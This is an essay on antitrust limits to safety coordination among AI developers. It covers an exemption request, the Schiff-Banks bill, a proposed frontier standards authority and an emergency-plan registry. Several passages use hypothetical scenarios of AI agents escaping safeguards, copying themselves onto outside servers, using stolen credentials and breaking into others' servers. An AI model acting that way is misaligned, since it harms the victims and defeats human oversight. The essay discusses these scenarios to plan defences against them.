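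Agreements on test standards also fall under the rule of reason. A shared test for hacking ability helps customers compare models, which is good for competition. But members can write a standard to exclude a rival. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to steel pipe makers who had packed a safety association's meeting to keep plastic pipe for electrical wiring out of its code. An equivalent in AI would be a test so expensive that only the largest developers could afford it, when a cheaper one would measure the same danger.

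An agreement to slow development is the hardest to defend, because it directly limits competition. A court might treat it as a naked restraint. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would struggle to justify it on safety grounds. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer may still slow down on its own, and a rival may follow its example, as long as they haven't agreed to do so.

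An agreement on safety testing can also become an agreement to slow down. If developers agree not to release any model until it passes a safety test, and every model in development fails, they have all slowed down. Their agreement is easier to defend if independent experts set the pass mark than if the companies raise it whenever they want more time.

### The argument over an exemption

In September, Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let frontier developers coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", meaning that leading companies would use safety rules to keep others out. A month earlier he had called competition among model developers "pretty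 ferocious" (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026), so he evidently thinks there is competition to protect.

Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share his doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

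In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether developers need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. One respondent wanted either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

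The experts preferred guidance in the form of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. According to an article in Just Security, however, such letters and the FTC's advisory opinions often take months. A new standards body can wait that long, but a security team that wants to warn a rival immediately would need general guidance that the agencies had already published.

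On 23 July 2026, the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, the Republican senator Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a narrower proposal in Congress, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Schiff's office presented it mainly as a way to fight distillation by foreign adversaries (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). According to Banks's office (2026), the bill would let AI companies share threat information and coordinate defensive measures against defined national security risks, while price-fixing and monopolisation would remain illegal.

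The protection would be an affirmative defence. According to PolicyRisk's (2026) summary of the bill, a company sued under antitrust law would have to show it was more likely than not that it had acted in good faith and only for security. The attorney general could still seek an injunction. The bill would therefore reduce the legal risk of sharing information, but companies could still be sued for it. It would cover a warning about a developer's own runaway agent only if the event fell under one of the defined risks, and it seems to offer little to companies that want to agree on a slowdown.

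The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and had received no vote by the end of August, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). In mid-October, Congress had not passed any federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began planning a joint standards body, which suggests they thought at least the planning was lawful. The case for an exemption is weak where developers only want to exchange threat data or agree on tests, because guidance would probably be enough. A coordinated slowdown faces a real legal obstacle, but Congress could remove it by setting limits for every developer, since the companies would then not need to agree among themselves.

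### Secrets, lawsuits and rivals

Confidentiality agreements and the fear of lawsuits also discourage developers from explaining their incidents to each other. Companies have to be especially careful with their lawyers' analysis of an incident, because sharing privileged legal advice with an outsider usually means losing the right to keep it out of court.

A phone call leaves less evidence for a plaintiff to find, but it has no special legal protection, and a court can compel the participants to testify. Ilya Sutskever's testimony revealed details of the OpenAI board's private call with Anthropic's leaders two years after it took place. An informal warning about an incident could become public in the same way.

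Commercial rivalry favours small, selective exchanges between people who trust each other, and would do so even if the lawyers approved every call. An engineer can ask a friend at a rival company to keep a tip within her team, but a body that sends the tip to six companies can't offer the same discretion.

Yet rivalry can also lead companies to want formal rules. A developer that already pays for careful monitoring gains if the law makes its competitors pay for it too, as OpenAI's proposal to California would. Such a rule may be harder for a small company to follow than for a large one.

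### Who pays for preparation

Even without legal or competitive pressures, developers might prepare too little for an AI emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the ability to respond to one is a public good. The company that pays for standby staff or holds back a release bears the whole cost, but everyone benefits.

Suppose that six developers can each spend $10 million a year on an emergency team, and that each team saves every developer $3 million in expected losses. If all six pay, each saves $18 million and spends $10 million, a net gain of $8 million. But a developer that lets the other five pay saves $15 million and spends nothing, while one that pays alone loses $7 million. Each developer is better off not paying, whatever the others do, so nobody pays and they all forgo the $8 million. The calculation leaves out potential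 victims such as Hugging Face, which would benefit but have no say in the decision.

This argument applies most strongly to shared preparation, which is therefore likely to suffer most. A developer gets much of the benefit of being able to shut down its own agents, because it avoids lawsuits and embarrassment. It gets much less of the benefit of maintaining a contact list that its rivals also use, or of publishing what it learnt from a near miss.

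Mengesha gives further reasons for underinvestment. Companies gain bargaining power with regulators and competitors by leaving their intentions vague. A company loses credibility if it raises too many false alarms, but misses real dangers if it sets its triggers too high. Somebody also has to keep the indicators up to date, and without steady funding this becomes an occasional check. Such work is still necessary even with better prevention. If safeguards stop 99% of escape attempts and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed.

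Uncertainty about other people's behaviour makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a catastrophe. They would all have preferred to cooperate, but when they didn't know where the danger threshold lay, each became less confident that the others would pay, and cooperation collapsed. AI developers disagree about the dangers and don't know how their rivals would respond to them. They could at least reduce their uncertainty about each other by disclosing their plans.

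### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI is the clearest recent case of private talks turning into a plan for a formal body. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the original idea in July 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, the leaders of other developers and European officials.

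Hassabis modeled his proposed AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US brokerage firms. The government would back it, and industry would provide most of its funding. It would test frontier models for cyber, biological and deception risks. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, with others for industry, government and open-source developers.

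Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The rules would apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed, but not to systems from start-ups or academics. Hassabis didn't explain how a US body would get Chinese developers to comply.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, though Elon Musk of xAI called it only a good starting point for discussion. Amodei supported the general direction but had argued in June for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models. The leaders thus agreed early that somebody should test frontier models, but not on who should have authority over the results.

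The public record is firmer for some later steps than for others:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July | Hassabis proposed a body with government backing | His published proposal |
| Before 12 September | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google privately discussed creating a standards body | Unnamed sources |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that began with Hassabis | OpenAI's statement |
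| 24 September | News emerged that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and launch by early 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| Early December | The companies had apparently announced no launch | No public announcement |

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* describes the private talks and places them before Amodei's essay of 12 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay. That confirmation supports the claim that the three companies were cooperating, but it does not show when they began.

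*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) attributes the tentative name and the timetable to people familiar with the plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports their explanation that the plan lacks government oversight, which the companies had wanted, because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. According to later reports, the authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce its decisions.

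Losing government backing would change the plan a great deal. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its rules. A private authority couldn't bar a developer from the market for refusing its tests, and it might have less protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court declined to apply antitrust law to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commission rates, largely because the Commission had the power to supervise them. Private standard-setters without such a supervisor have to rely on the rule of reason.

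Before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". He has an interest in the answer because Cohere competes with all three companies, but antitrust courts would ask much the same questions. Open membership and an independent majority on the board would meet part of his objection. The companies haven't published a charter that would show whether they intend either.

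Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has argued that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination. This argument is stronger against a joint slowdown than against common tests. It also depends on companies bearing the harm from their own accidents. When an agent breaks into someone else's servers, the victim bears much of the harm, so the developer's incentive to be careful is weaker than Zuckerberg suggests.

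In early December, the authority still lacked the public features of a formal body: named members, a written mandate and set procedures. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair. On 4 December, he was at Buckingham Palace to support a separate set of principles that King Charles had convened companies to discuss. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation. The signatories of the White House Accord must hire external auditors by 31 December. If the authority launches in 2027, its first task may be to certify auditors who are already working.

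### A registry of emergency plans

Mengesha proposes a different kind of formal arrangement, a Scenario Response Registry. It would show in advance what each organisation intends to do when several have to respond together. Developers' safety frameworks already contain triggers for action, but these mostly concern what a company does with its own models.

A public authority would run the registry. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, such as an agent copying itself onto outside servers or a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. Developers, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan in a standard format. Each plan would state what would make the organization act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point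 out gaps and overlaps.

For example, a developer might promise to stop a test within 15 minutes and call the cloud provider within an hour if an agent uses stolen credentials. The cloud provider might promise to suspend the affected account after receiving a verified report. Each plan looks fine on its own, but nobody has agreed to verify the report. If the two companies discover this during an actual attack, the agent keeps its access while they argue over who should do it.

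The list of scenarios could be public, while only the relevant organisations and the authority would see individual plans. Restricting access to the plans is sensible because they could show an attacker how long a developer takes to respond. But developers are among the relevant organisations, so they might read each other's promises to suspend a release, and rivals who exchange information about future releases risk violating antitrust law. The authority could let a developer see its rivals' emergency contacts and technical steps but not their release decisions.

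In regular tabletop exercises, participants would talk through scenarios to test the plans and get the kind of practice that Boston's responders had before the marathon bombing. The organisers would use the results and lessons from real incidents to update the scenarios.

Companies might still file plans with detailed promises that they have no ability or intention to keep, which Mengesha calls performative compliance. Promising that a team will respond within an hour is much cheaper than staffing that team every night. A specific promise also creates legal risk, because a plaintiff can cite it if the company breaks it, so the legally safest plan is a long one that commits the company to very little.

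The proposed remedy is to attach incentives to the plans. Better plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts, and a company could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when its trigger was met. The bond would deter some false promises, but it would also give a company reason to choose a trigger it would rarely meet, and perhaps to avoid looking closely for signs that it had met it. Unannounced exercises would be harder to evade, because it is easy to see whether a company answers the phone.

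Companies that can read each other's plans could also free-ride. If Google promises to keep a large emergency team on duty, a competitor may decide it doesn't need one. The registry would work better if the authority set a minimum that every participant had to provide.

Mengesha thinks a simple version could begin with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. It could start in one country or between two, if the procedures were compatible enough to combine later. That seems achievable, although the willing participants may be the ones who need it least.

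### Rules, audits and plans

A standards body decides what every developer should do, while a registry records what each developer says it will do. The difference matters most when developers disagree, because they can't adopt a common test until they settle what it should measure, but each can file its own plan right away. If those plans are too weak, a registry is a poor substitute for rules, because publishing the plans doesn't improve them.

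Either arrangement needs someone to check compliance. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. His proposal would protect the rules from political interference, but not from the influence of the companies that pay the auditors. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary document from the White House and leading developers as a path to self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered.

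Some proposals combine private checks with public law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in September.

Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic has also pitched a draft bill to lawmakers, and a company spokesperson broadly confirmed this. Under the bill, developers could pay their evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a judge to halt the model.

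Such a law would provide the enforcement that the Standards Authority seems to lack. It would also prevent a common weakness of private governance, which is that members can leave when a rule becomes expensive to follow. The registry fills a different gap. An evaluator can identify a dangerous model without establishing who will call a hospital whose systems the model's agent has entered.

### What formality costs

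A formal body can lose much of the speed and candour that made informal contact useful. Its rules could even make a quick call seem improper. An engineer who used to phone a friend might fill in the organisation's new form instead.

Officials disagree about how serious this is. At a conference in Singapore in October, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that countries can't rely on "ad hoc arrangements" to share information and report incidents. At the same event, Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, warned against handing cybersecurity to slow-moving international institutions, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Both could be right, since Gill is concerned about who gets left out and Cairncross about how long decisions take. A body can require its members to warn everyone affected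 without making them wait for a meeting.

A safe harbour could preserve some candour, depending on what it covers. The Banks-Schiff bill would protect companies only from antitrust claims, while GovAI's proposal concerns honest reports that might otherwise expose a company to other lawsuits. A developer reporting an attack by its own agent may need both kinds of protection. So that staff can act quickly, the rule should also list in advance what they may share, such as a compromised server's address, because a cautious employee will still ask a lawyer first if the defence depends on proving good faith in court.

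Anonymised reports can help people admit mistakes, and they would suit a voluntary reporting system. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July that would create such a system for AI safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). But removing the company's name makes it harder to ask follow-up questions. In NASA's aviation reporting system, staff can contact the person who filed a report before removing identifying details. The same method could work for AI near misses, but not for urgent warnings, because a victim needs to know whose agent is on its servers.

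Standing liaison staff are better suited to those warnings. A formal body could authorise them to call first and complete the paperwork the next day. The paperwork could record only who called whom, when, and which systems were at risk, and the explanation could follow once investigators had examined the logs. A regulator could later check whether the warning was late, and engineers wouldn't have to put early, possibly wrong guesses about the cause in writing.
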